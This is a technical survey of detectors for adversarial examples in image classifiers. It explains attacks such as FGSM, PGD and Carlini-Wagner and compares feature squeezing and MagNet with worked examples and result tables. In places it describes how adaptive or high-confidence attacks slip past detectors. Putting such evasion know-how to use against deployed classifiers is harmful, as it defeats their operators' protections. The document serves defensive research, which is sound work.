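# Detecting Adversarial Examples in Image Classification: Seven Detectors Compared

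## Adversarial examples, detectors and the terms of the comparison

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which process an image in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the output of the one before. The numbers a layer outputs are called activations. The last layer outputs one raw score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

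An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly, although a person would notice little or no change. Attacks on simple linear classifiers date from 2004, as Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues recount in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019). The subject became popular only after Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks with excellent results on images had the same weakness.

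Some researchers try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, for example, they add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Others leave the classifier, called the victim classifier, unchanged and add a detector, which decides whether an input is adversarial and rejects it if so. The seven detectors compared here, published between 2017 and 2021, all take the second approach, but they look for traces of an attack in different places, and their inventors tested them against different attacks.

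### What counts as an adversarial example

Write C for the victim classifier and x for an image that it labels correctly. In the definition that Shiqing Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) give in *NIC*, a valid image x′ is an adversarial example if

C(x′) ≠ C(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where Δ measures the distance between the two images and ε is the largest distance allowed. This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so the first condition becomes C(x′) = t, with t different from C(x). Targeted attacks are harder: they tend to need larger changes and succeed less often, according to Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review that also tests several detectors side by side.

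The distance limit stands in for the real requirement, that a person would still give the image its old label. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) points out that human perception is hard to model or test, so researchers settle for "changed by no more than ε". The definition also requires x to start out correctly labelled, so an ordinary mistake on an unaltered photograph is not an adversarial example.

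*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defines an adversarial example more broadly, without x or ε, as an image that does not occur naturally for the task and on which the classifier disagrees with prevailing human judgement. Shiqing Ma's group also tested attacks that imitate dirt on the camera lens, change the lighting or paste a rectangle onto the picture. These changes can be large and plainly visible, and the attacker never computes a distance. They fit the *MagNet* definition but not the ε definition. Unless stated otherwise, "adversarial example" below means the kind limited by ε.

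### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers commonly use one of three norms for Δ. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Take an image of four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and alter it in two ways:

| Altered image | What changed | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
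|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | one pixel, by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | every pixel, by 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The uniform brightening and the single bright dot are equally large in L2. An L∞ limit of 0.2 allows the brightening but not the dot, while an L0 limit of one pixel does the reverse. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret a value of ε. Some experiments use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an L∞ limit of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second. Researchers have not agreed on which norm comes closest to human vision, so Meng and Chen evaluated their defence on all three.

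### The attacks by name

Most of the attacks that recur in the detector papers use the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. The loss is the measure of error that training pushes down. An attacker pushes it up again, or pursues some similar aim, under a constraint:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, raises the loss while keeping the change to every pixel within ε, an L∞ limit.
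- BIM, the basic iterative method, is the repeated form of FGSM and keeps to the same L∞ limit.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, looks for the highest loss within distance ε of the original, in L2, L∞ or L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).
- DeepFool minimises the distance, usually L2, that the image must travel before the classifier changes its label.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, seeks a chosen wrong label while altering only a small number of pixels, so the quantity it holds down is L0.
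- The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a term that falls as the wrong label overtakes the others, and it comes in L0, L2 and L∞ versions.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are designed to increase the classifier's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its images land just across the boundary between two labels. CW has a confidence setting that controls how far the wrong label must lead, so its images can land just across the boundary or well past it. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the version with a high setting as a separate attack, the high confidence attack, whose purpose is to fool detectors. High-confidence examples also tend to transfer better, meaning that images made to fool one classifier are more likely to fool another. A detector that catches CW at its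 default setting may still fail at a higher one, so a description of a test should include the attack's settings as well as its name.

### What rejection adds

A classifier assigns a label to every input, however robust it is. Meng and Chen give the example of a digit classifier that receives an image with no digit in it and must still output a digit. A detector makes it possible to reject such an input, and a person or system can then act on the rejection. Xu and colleagues mention a system that alerts its user, and an autonomous drone that flies back to base when it detects a suspicious input. The operator of an online classifier can trace suspicious images to the client that sent them and block that client.

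Their most interesting argument is that detecting failed attacks is useful. Even against the strongest defence, an attacker will now and then get lucky, and in a field like malware detection one success may be enough. A detector that also flags the failed attempts before that success warns the operator while the attacker is still searching.

A detector can also work alongside a hardened classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that when the hardened classifier and the original one disagree about an image, it is useful to know whether an attack is the reason. They also say that some researchers turned to detection because no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that carefully built attacks have since defeated detectors as well.

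A detector rejects an altered image without labelling it, whereas a truly robust classifier would label it correctly. Worse, every detector also rejects some clean images that the classifier it protects would have labelled correctly.

### Feature source, score and threshold

All seven detectors have three parts: a feature source, a score and a threshold. The feature source is where the detector takes its measurements, which can be the pixels, the hidden layers between input and output, or the classifier's output. The detector uses these measurements to compute a score for each input, and rejects the input when the score reaches the threshold. Some detectors instead reject low scores. Deep neural rejection, for instance, rejects an image when its best class score is too low. Flipping the sign of such scores ensures that a higher score always means a more suspicious image.

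Feature squeezing and MagNet both appeared in 2017. Feature squeezing uses the classifier's output, while MagNet uses the pixels and, in a second version of its test, the output as well. The next two detectors use the hidden layers. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Xingjun Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector, and Shiqing Ma's group presented neural network invariant checking (NIC) in 2019. Deep neural rejection, also from 2019, uses a few layers at or near the end of the network. *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics* (Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues, 2020) presented a detector that uses the pixels. SFAD, from *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021), uses the last layers and the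 victim classifier's own prediction.

The detectors also differ in their training data. LID and the natural scene statistics detector are supervised, which means they learn from both clean images and adversarial examples. The other five are called unsupervised because they learn from clean images only, although deep neural rejection and SFAD do use the class labels of those images.

A common objection to supervised detectors is that they recognize only the attacks in their training set. Meng and Chen cite an earlier detector that flagged many clean images when trained on slightly altered ones, and missed slight alterations when trained on heavily altered images. The objection is serious but not decisive, since different attacks may leave similar traces. Xingjun Ma and colleagues report that measurements from a simple attack can potentially be used to detect more complex ones. Unsupervised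 detectors don't require a choice of attacks to train on, but they assume that an attack will push the image outside the range of clean images at the place where the detector measures.

### Counting successes and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags three of the four adversarial images and one of the four clean ones, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces the false positive rate to 0% but also reduces the detection rate to 50%.

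The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. The eight images above form 16 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and the adversarial image has the higher score in 14 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is useful for judging a score, but a deployed detector must use one threshold, usually one that gives few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently there.

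Some percentages in these papers measure the accuracy of the whole system rather than the detection rate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen report more than 99% accuracy against nine of ten attacks. They count a decision as correct if MagNet rejects the adversarial image, or if it lets the image through and the image is labelled correctly after a second component tries to repair it. Sotgiu and colleagues also count every altered image that their system either rejects or labels correctly, including images altered too little to fool the classifier. At small ε, such an accuracy can therefore be high even if the detector contributes nothing. The definition in the Aldahdooh review is stricter because it excludes altered images that failed to fool the victim classifier. This makes it a better measure of protection, but it doesn't cover the failed attempts that Xu's group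 hoped to catch.

### What the attacker knows

Papers use different names for an attack by someone who knows everything about the victim classifier and nothing about the detector. The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues calls it a white-box attack, the MagNet paper calls it a "blackbox" attack, and *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which presents another detector, calls it "grey-box". The names differ because some authors use them for the attacker's knowledge of the classifier, some for knowledge of the detector, and some for both.

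| Work | Black box | Grey box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, review | can only query the classifier | knows the classifier's training data, not its architecture | knows the classifier in full |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, SFAD | knows nothing about the classifier | knows only the classifier's inputs and outputs | knows the classifier in full |
| Meng and Chen | knows the classifier, not the defence's parameters | knows the classifier and all of the defence except its parameters | knows the classifier and the defence |
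| Sotgiu and colleagues | unaware of the defence | unaware of the defence | knows the classifier and the defence |

Below, "white box", "grey box" and "black box" describe what the attacker knows about the victim classifier only, as the review defines them. The review uses a separate scale for the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and which features it uses, but not its architecture or training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the detector. Meng and Chen's "graybox" attacker knows more than a limited-knowledge attacker, lacking only the trained parameters, so it needs its own description wherever it comes up.

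An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Xu and colleagues contrast it with a "static" attack, which ignores the defence. An attacker with perfect knowledge who runs plain FGSM makes no use of that knowledge, so a perfect-knowledge test is only as hard as the attack it uses. Sotgiu and colleagues argue that tests with unaware attackers are overly optimistic. An attack that ignores the detector may well move an image into the region that the detector rejects, and a small change to the attack is often enough to avoid that region.

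The attackers in the review's own experiments have zero knowledge of the detectors, even in the tests it labels white box. Its detection rates are therefore comparable to MagNet's "blackbox" results. Sotgiu's "white-box" results and those from the "white-box adaptive attack" on NIC involve attackers with perfect knowledge, which is a harder test for a detector.

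## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

An 8-bit greyscale pixel can take 256 values, and a 24-bit colour pixel about 16 million. People need far fewer to recognise what an image shows, and they can understand most pictures in black and white. Xu and colleagues based feature squeezing on this surplus. The classifier accepts every possible value, so an attacker can search a huge number of images that look alike to a person until one gets a wrong label. Squeezing turns many of these images into the same simpler image, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from and may remove the attacker's change entirely.

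The detector runs the victim classifier on the original image and on one or more squeezed copies, then compares the predictions. A large difference suggests an attack. The squeezers need no training, but the classifier must run again for every squeezed copy.

### Three squeezers

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that encode each pixel or colour channel. For a depth of i bits, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes

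round((2^i − 1) · x) / (2^i − 1).

At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so the only values left are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Multiplying a pixel value of 0.53 by 7 gives 3.71, which rounds to 4, so the squeezed value is 4/7, or about 0.57. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.56, the product is 3.92, which also rounds to 4, so squeezing removes the change. If the attacker lowers it to 0.48, the product is 3.36, which rounds to 3. The squeezed value is then 3/7, or about 0.43, so squeezing has enlarged a change of 0.05 to about 0.14.

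The effect of rounding depends on whether the change crosses a rounding boundary. For this pixel, the nearest boundary is at 0.50, which is 0.03 away. Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation for this reason. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a related problem in networks that round their hidden activations, where a small change to the image grows from layer to layer until it pushes activations across a boundary.

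An attacker who knows about a 1-bit squeezer can exploit it. Xu's group describes an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the squeezer turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The group therefore advises against classifying the squeezed image alone. Comparing the two predictions exposes the trick, because the original image is grey and the squeezed one shows a digit.

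Fewer bits remove more of an attack but also more of the picture. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well ordinary classifiers label clean images after this kind of rounding. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes) and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

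| Values per channel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 bit) | 98.8% | 38.3% | 50.8% |
| 8 (3 bits) | not reported | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| 16 (4 bits) | not reported | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| 32 (5 bits) | not reported | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 256 (no squeezing) | 99.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, far from the 1-bit cutoff at 0.5. A change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel across that cutoff if it starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Photographs contain values from the whole range, so some pixels will be near a cutoff wherever the cutoffs are placed. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which using fewer, more widely spaced values makes it harder for an attacker to push pixels from one value to the next but loses more detail.

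The second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. In a 2 × 2 window, the pixel to be replaced is at the lower right. Because four values have two in the middle, Xu's group use the larger of the two. Suppose the window contains 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and, at the lower right, 0.1. The filter returns 0.1. If an attacker changes the last pixel to 1.0, the two middle values become 0.1 and 0.2, and the filter returns 0.2, so a change of 0.9 in the pixel changes the output by only 0.1. Median filters remove isolated black and white dots well and keep the edges of objects fairly sharp.

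Non-local means, the third squeezer, replaces each small patch of the image with a weighted average of similar patches found in a larger search area. Averaging cancels out noise that has a mean of zero but preserves edges that recur in many patches. A setting such as 13-3-2 means a search area of 13 × 13 pixels, patches of 3 × 3 pixels and a filter strength of 2. Xu's group did not use this squeezer on MNIST because digits contain too few similar patches.

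### From predictions to a score

Write g(x) for the list of softmax probabilities that the classifier gives for image x. The score is the L1 distance between the lists for the original and the squeezed image:

score(x) = Σ |g(x) − g(squeezed x)|.

The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one label before squeezing and certain of a different one after. If a classifier with three labels gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) before squeezing and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) after, the differences are 0.70, 0.62 and 0.08, so the score is 1.40. If a clean image with the same initial probabilities changes to (0.85, 0.12, 0.03), the differences are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, so the score is 0.10. Any threshold between these two scores separates the images.

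Feature squeezing can detect an attack even if the model still mislabels the squeezed image. In their conference talk, Xu and colleagues show a picture of an airplane that the model labels "truck" with 99.9% confidence after a BIM attack. Median smoothing restores the label "airplane". After a JSMA attack on the same picture, the model predicts "automobile" with 56.5% confidence, and median smoothing changes the prediction to "ship". That label is also wrong, but the change may be enough to reveal the attack.

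A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so the full detector uses several squeezers and keeps the highest score. If bit-depth reduction gives 0.10 for an image and median smoothing gives 1.40, the joint score is 1.40. This works as long as at least one squeezer disrupts the attack. But a clean image also gets the score of whichever squeezer changes its prediction most, so each added squeezer tends to raise the scores of clean images. The defender must then accept more false alarms or set a higher threshold.

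### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

Xu's group attacked the first 100 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks were white-box, with full knowledge of the classifier but none of the detector. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool had no target. JSMA and the three versions of CW each ran twice, once with the next label in the list as the target and once with the classifier's least likely label, which brought the total to eleven attacks. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which all eleven ran. The group dropped DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet.

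They added an equal number of clean images, set the thresholds on one half of the collection and tested on the other half. The thresholds aimed at a false positive rate below 5%. The best joint detectors gave these results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit, 2 × 2 median | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) |
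| Detection rate | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.942 |
| Failed attacks flagged | 20.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The false positive rate on ImageNet exceeded its target by a fair margin. The detectors also flagged 20 to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier, well above the rate for clean images. This gives some support to the group's idea of catching attackers while they are still searching for an image that works.

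The group chose these combinations of squeezers after trying several on the same attacks, so the rates are probably a little optimistic, even though the threshold depends only on clean images.

Detection rates differ widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. The next table lists these rates for single squeezers and for the joint detectors. For JSMA and CW, the results are for the version that targets the next label.

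| Attack | MNIST, 1-bit | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, 5-bit | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, non-local | CIFAR-10, joint | ImageNet, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 100% | 73% | 0% | 19% | 13% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM (L∞) | 98% | 28% | 5% | 55% | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| CW (L∞) | 100% | 100% | 38% | 98% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepFool (L2) | not run | not run | 51% | 72% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
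| CW (L2) | 100% | 94% | 81% | 98% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| CW (L0) | 56% | 82% | 10% | 98% | 8% | 98% | 98% |
| JSMA (L0) | 100% | 94% | 4% | 84% | 29% | 84% | not run |

The test set had at most about 50 images per attack, and fewer for attacks that often failed, so one image can change a rate by two percentage points or more.

Bit-depth reduction suits L∞ and L2 attacks, which spread small changes over many pixels, because rounding can absorb those changes. It can't undo the large changes that L0 attacks make to a few pixels, such as turning black to white. Median smoothing removes these pixels because they stand out from their neighbours. The CW L0 results fit this pattern on both datasets, but the JSMA results on MNIST don't, because the 1-bit squeezer detected every JSMA image. Predictions on clean digits barely change under 1-bit squeezing, so the detection threshold there is only 0.0005.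 JSMA's images had a mean confidence of about 75%, which leaves room for small shifts that exceed this threshold.

On colour images, median smoothing accounts for most of the detections. By itself, it detected 83.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10. Adding the other two squeezers raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by about four on ImageNet.

The classifier assigns lower confidence to DeepFool's images than to most CW images, which limits the score. Suppose an image has probability 0.55 for the wrong label and 0.45 for the right one, and squeezing changes these to 0.10 and 0.90. Squeezing restores the correct label, but the score is 0.90, below the joint threshold of 1.14 on CIFAR-10.

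Detection also depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator will accept. To compare their detector with MagNet, Xu's group lowered its false positive rate to 0.4% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Its detection rate fell to 79% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with MagNet's 96% and 50%. Sharma and Chen (2018) found in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that the published rates fall when the same kinds of attack are stronger than the ones Xu's group tested.

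Squeezers can also be combined with adversarial training. Xu's group tested this on MNIST using PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training. The adversarially trained classifier alone labelled 15% of the images correctly. An ordinary classifier with a 1-bit squeezer labelled 88% correctly, and the adversarially trained classifier with the same squeezer labelled 94% correctly. These figures measure classification accuracy rather than detection, and the attacker again knew nothing about the squeezer.

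### Why predictions survive squeezing, or fail to

Feature squeezing assumes that squeezing changes a model's predictions on adversarial images but not on clean ones. Neither part of this assumption holds fully. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing cut accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3% and raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.3% to 77.3%. With 1-bit squeezing on the same dataset, predictions changed completely on so many clean images that the threshold had to be raised to 1.9997, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

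Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a condition for such changes. Call the lead of the highest logit over the second highest the margin. An alteration of the image can change the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × (Euclidean distance that the logits move).

An image with a margin of 3 therefore keeps its label unless the logits move by at least 2.1. This applies to both clean and attacked images, so the label of a clean image with a small margin can also change easily.

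They tested six mild alterations: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. On clean data, the stability of a prediction was a worse guide to its correctness than the classifier's own confidence, and measuring it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Stability was more useful for detecting images attacked with PGD at an L∞ limit of 2/255, separating them from clean images with an AUC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to have the higher confidence. This is good evidence for the basic idea of feature squeezing, although their alterations and score differ from Xu's.

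The condition also helps explain why squeezing works so well against CW. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change tends not to produce a large margin unless the attacker raises the confidence setting. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short companion paper, similarly argues that CW's changes are easy to squeeze away partly because they are so small.

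The results for FGSM and BIM are harder to explain. Both attacks are older and simpler than CW, yet the joint detector missed 79% of FGSM images and 45% of BIM images on CIFAR-10. Xu's group suspects that the squeezers handle these attacks less well because they make larger changes to the image. The group's measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. BIM's images had a mean L2 distance of 0.37 and a mean L∞ distance of 0.008. The L∞ version of CW made larger changes on both measures (0.45 and 0.012), yet the detector caught 98% of those images.

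Larger margins could be part of the reason, since BIM uses its whole allowance to increase the error. On ImageNet, BIM's images had higher confidence than CW L∞'s, 99.7% against 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, CW L∞'s images had slightly higher confidence, so margins can't be the whole reason.

### Later detectors that compare predictions

Liang and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), also compare predictions before and after squeezing, but they adjust the squeezer to each image. They measure the image's entropy, which is low for plain images and high for detailed ones. They group pixel values into two intervals for plain images, four for moderately detailed ones, and six for detailed ones, which they also smooth. Their detector rejects an image if squeezing changes its predicted label. This rule needs no threshold, but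 it ignores how far the probabilities shift. It rejects an image whose probabilities change from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52), an L1 score of only 0.08, but accepts one whose probabilities change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.45), a score of 0.88.

VisionGuard, the detector in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2020), uses high-quality JPEG compression as its squeezer. It replaces the L1 distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each probability in one list by the logarithm of its ratio to the matching probability in the other list, and sums the results. The order of the lists matters, so *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023), which extends VisionGuard to sequences of images, computes both orders and keeps the smaller value. For the two images in the earlier example, the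 smaller values are about 1.15 and 0.011. They differ by a factor of roughly 100, compared with 14 for the L1 scores of 1.40 and 0.10. KL divergence shrinks small shifts much more than large ones, but it ranks these two images in the same order.

More recent detectors use more than the classifier's output. BEYOND (2024) uses a second network to check whether an image's features stay stable when the image is altered. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that this network added about 12 times as many parameters as the protected classifier has. The detector in that paper instead checks for inconsistencies between the classifier's own layers, so it needs no second network.

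Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, also round pixel values, but to prime numbers. They scale each pixel to a whole number, then use a secret bit for that pixel to decide whether to round up or down to a neighbouring prime. A pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. Their "absorption radius" is the distance from a pixel to the nearer prime, which limits how large a change the rounding can remove. At a scale of four digits, the radius is at most about 0.0018, smaller than the 0.0039 step between 8-bit pixel values, so they expect most attacks to alter some of the rounded values.

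Their detector compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the classifier's feature space and checks for a mismatch. It does not classify the rounded image. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it distinguished clean from attacked images with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks. Accuracy fell to 85.7% for Gaussian blur because it distorts both sets of neighbours in a similar way.

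Kaul and colleagues ran feature squeezing on the same attacks. Its accuracy was 86% on CW, 74% on PGD, 61% on FGSM, and between 50% and 53% on blur, rotation and changes to an image's frequencies. Guessing gives 50% if half the images are clean. *KoALA* (2025), which presents another detector, also reports that feature squeezing had low detection of FGSM on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ limit of 2/255. Both retests agree with Xu's own results on FGSM, but they disagree with each other on CW, where *KoALA* also reports low detection. The near-perfect CW rates of the original experiment may therefore not carry over to other classifiers and settings.

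*AEGIS* (2026) objects more broadly that most detectors of this family track only a few measures of instability and ignore what the image depicts. They may therefore miss an alteration that fits the scene and survives every squeezer.

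## MagNet: measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image

A squeezer alters every image by the same fixed rule. MagNet instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained only on clean images to reproduce the kind of image the classifier handles. MagNet rejects an image if the copy is poor or if the classifier's predictions for the image and the copy differ too much.

### The manifold hypothesis

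An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Handwritten digits differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images of a given kind lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions. A curved sheet of paper in a room is a simple example of a manifold. Two numbers locate a point on the sheet, and a random point in the room is almost certainly not on it. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, gives 10 or 50 as example dimensions for the MNIST manifold.

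Meng and Chen expect adversarial examples to lie off the manifold of natural images with high probability, and they give two reasons why a classifier mislabels them. An image far from the manifold may belong to no class, but the classifier must still choose a label. If the image is close to the manifold, it does have a proper label, but the classifier may generalise poorly to images just off the manifold. MagNet therefore uses detectors to reject distant images and a reformer to move nearby ones back towards the manifold before classification.

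### Training an autoencoder on clean images

The manifold of images of digits or dogs has no known formula, so MagNet estimates an image's distance from it with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the image x into a hidden representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into an image, ae(x). Training reduces the mean squared error between x and ae(x) over a set of clean images.

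A network that could copy anything perfectly would be useless for detection, so the designer has to make copying difficult. One common way is to make the hidden representation smaller than the image, so that the network keeps only what it needs to rebuild the training images. Another is to use a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with random noise added and must output the image without it.

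MagNet's autoencoders are very small, with three filters in each hidden layer. One of the two for MNIST averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, which leaves 3 × 14 × 14 = 588 hidden values for 784 pixels. The other has no such bottleneck, and neither does the autoencoder for CIFAR-10, which Meng and Chen trained with a little Gaussian noise instead. The CIFAR-10 network has three layers of 3 × 3 filters, so each output pixel depends only on the 7 × 7 pixels around it. The network can detect unusual local texture but not whether the whole picture looks like a dog, which makes it a much cruder model of natural images than the word "manifold" suggests.

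### Reconstruction error

MagNet's basic score is the size of the difference between the image and its copy:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖.

Meng and Chen use both the L1 and L2 norms because they are sensitive to different kinds of error. Suppose the autoencoder's copy of one four-pixel image is wrong by 0.09 at every pixel, and its copy of another is wrong by 0.30 at one pixel and 0.02 at the other three. Both copies have an L1 error of 0.36, but their L2 errors are 0.18 and 0.30, because L2 gives more weight to the one large error. Meng and Chen set a separate threshold for each detector using clean images, and MagNet rejects an image if any detector's score exceeds its threshold.

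### Divergence between two predictions

An autoencoder may copy an adversarial image closely enough to keep the reconstruction error low. Meng and Chen observed that the classifier's predictions for the image and its copy can still differ a great deal in such cases. They therefore added a score that compares the two lists of softmax probabilities, P for the image and Q for the copy. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

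JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

Unlike the KL divergence that VisionGuard uses, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value whichever list comes first. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical lists to about 0.69 for lists with no label in common.

The score fails when the classifier is almost certain of the same label on both the image and its reconstruction. Suppose there are two labels, and the wrong label's logit leads by 20 on an adversarial image and by 10 on its reconstruction. Although the lead has halved, softmax gives the wrong label a probability of 0.999999998 before reconstruction and 0.99995 after, so the divergence is only 0.000016.

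The remedy is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 10 the leads shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to 0.018, more than a thousand times its former value. No single temperature suits every image, as a second pair of leads makes clear:

| Lead on the image and on its copy | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
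|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0.000016 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 80 and 40 | almost 0 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The divergence for clean images also changes with temperature, so a larger value in the table doesn't guarantee detection. But the pattern matches what Meng and Chen found on CIFAR-10, where a low temperature worked better against low-confidence CW examples and a high temperature worked better against high-confidence ones. They used detectors at temperatures of both 10 and 40.

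Feature squeezing computes a similar score without a temperature. For the leads of 20 and 10, its L1 score would be about 0.00009, below even the 0.0005 threshold that Xu's group used for the 1-bit squeezer on MNIST.

The larger difference is that MagNet learns how to alter the image. Training pushes the autoencoder to leave clean images nearly unchanged, whereas a fixed squeezer can ruin them, as 1-bit rounding does on CIFAR-10. But MagNet needs a set of clean images of the right kind, and a new autoencoder for each new kind. A squeezer's effect is also easier to predict, because rounding removes any change that stays within a rounding interval, and there is no such guarantee for an autoencoder.

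### The reformer

An image that passes the detectors goes through an autoencoder once more, this time one called the reformer, and the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. On MNIST, the reformer is the same network as one of the detectors. Meng and Chen want it to keep the labels of clean images unchanged and to bring adversarial images close to clean ones. They considered adding random noise instead, but noise alters an image whether it is clean or adversarial.

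The reformer repairs images but does not detect adversarial ones. If it restores the right label to an adversarial image that every detector missed, MagNet's accuracy goes up while its detection rate stays the same. The published figures combine the effects of detection and repair.

### Results by attack and confidence level

Meng and Chen ran untargeted attacks on the classifier without MagNet, so the attacker knew nothing about the defense. They used two reconstruction-error detectors on MNIST, and one reconstruction-error detector and two divergence detectors on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of altered images that the bare classifier labels correctly, and the share that MagNet either rejects or labels correctly. The values of ε assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

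| Attack | MNIST ε | Bare | MagNet | CIFAR-10 ε | Bare | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100% |
| BIM (L∞) | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM (L∞) | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| BIM (L2 version) | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
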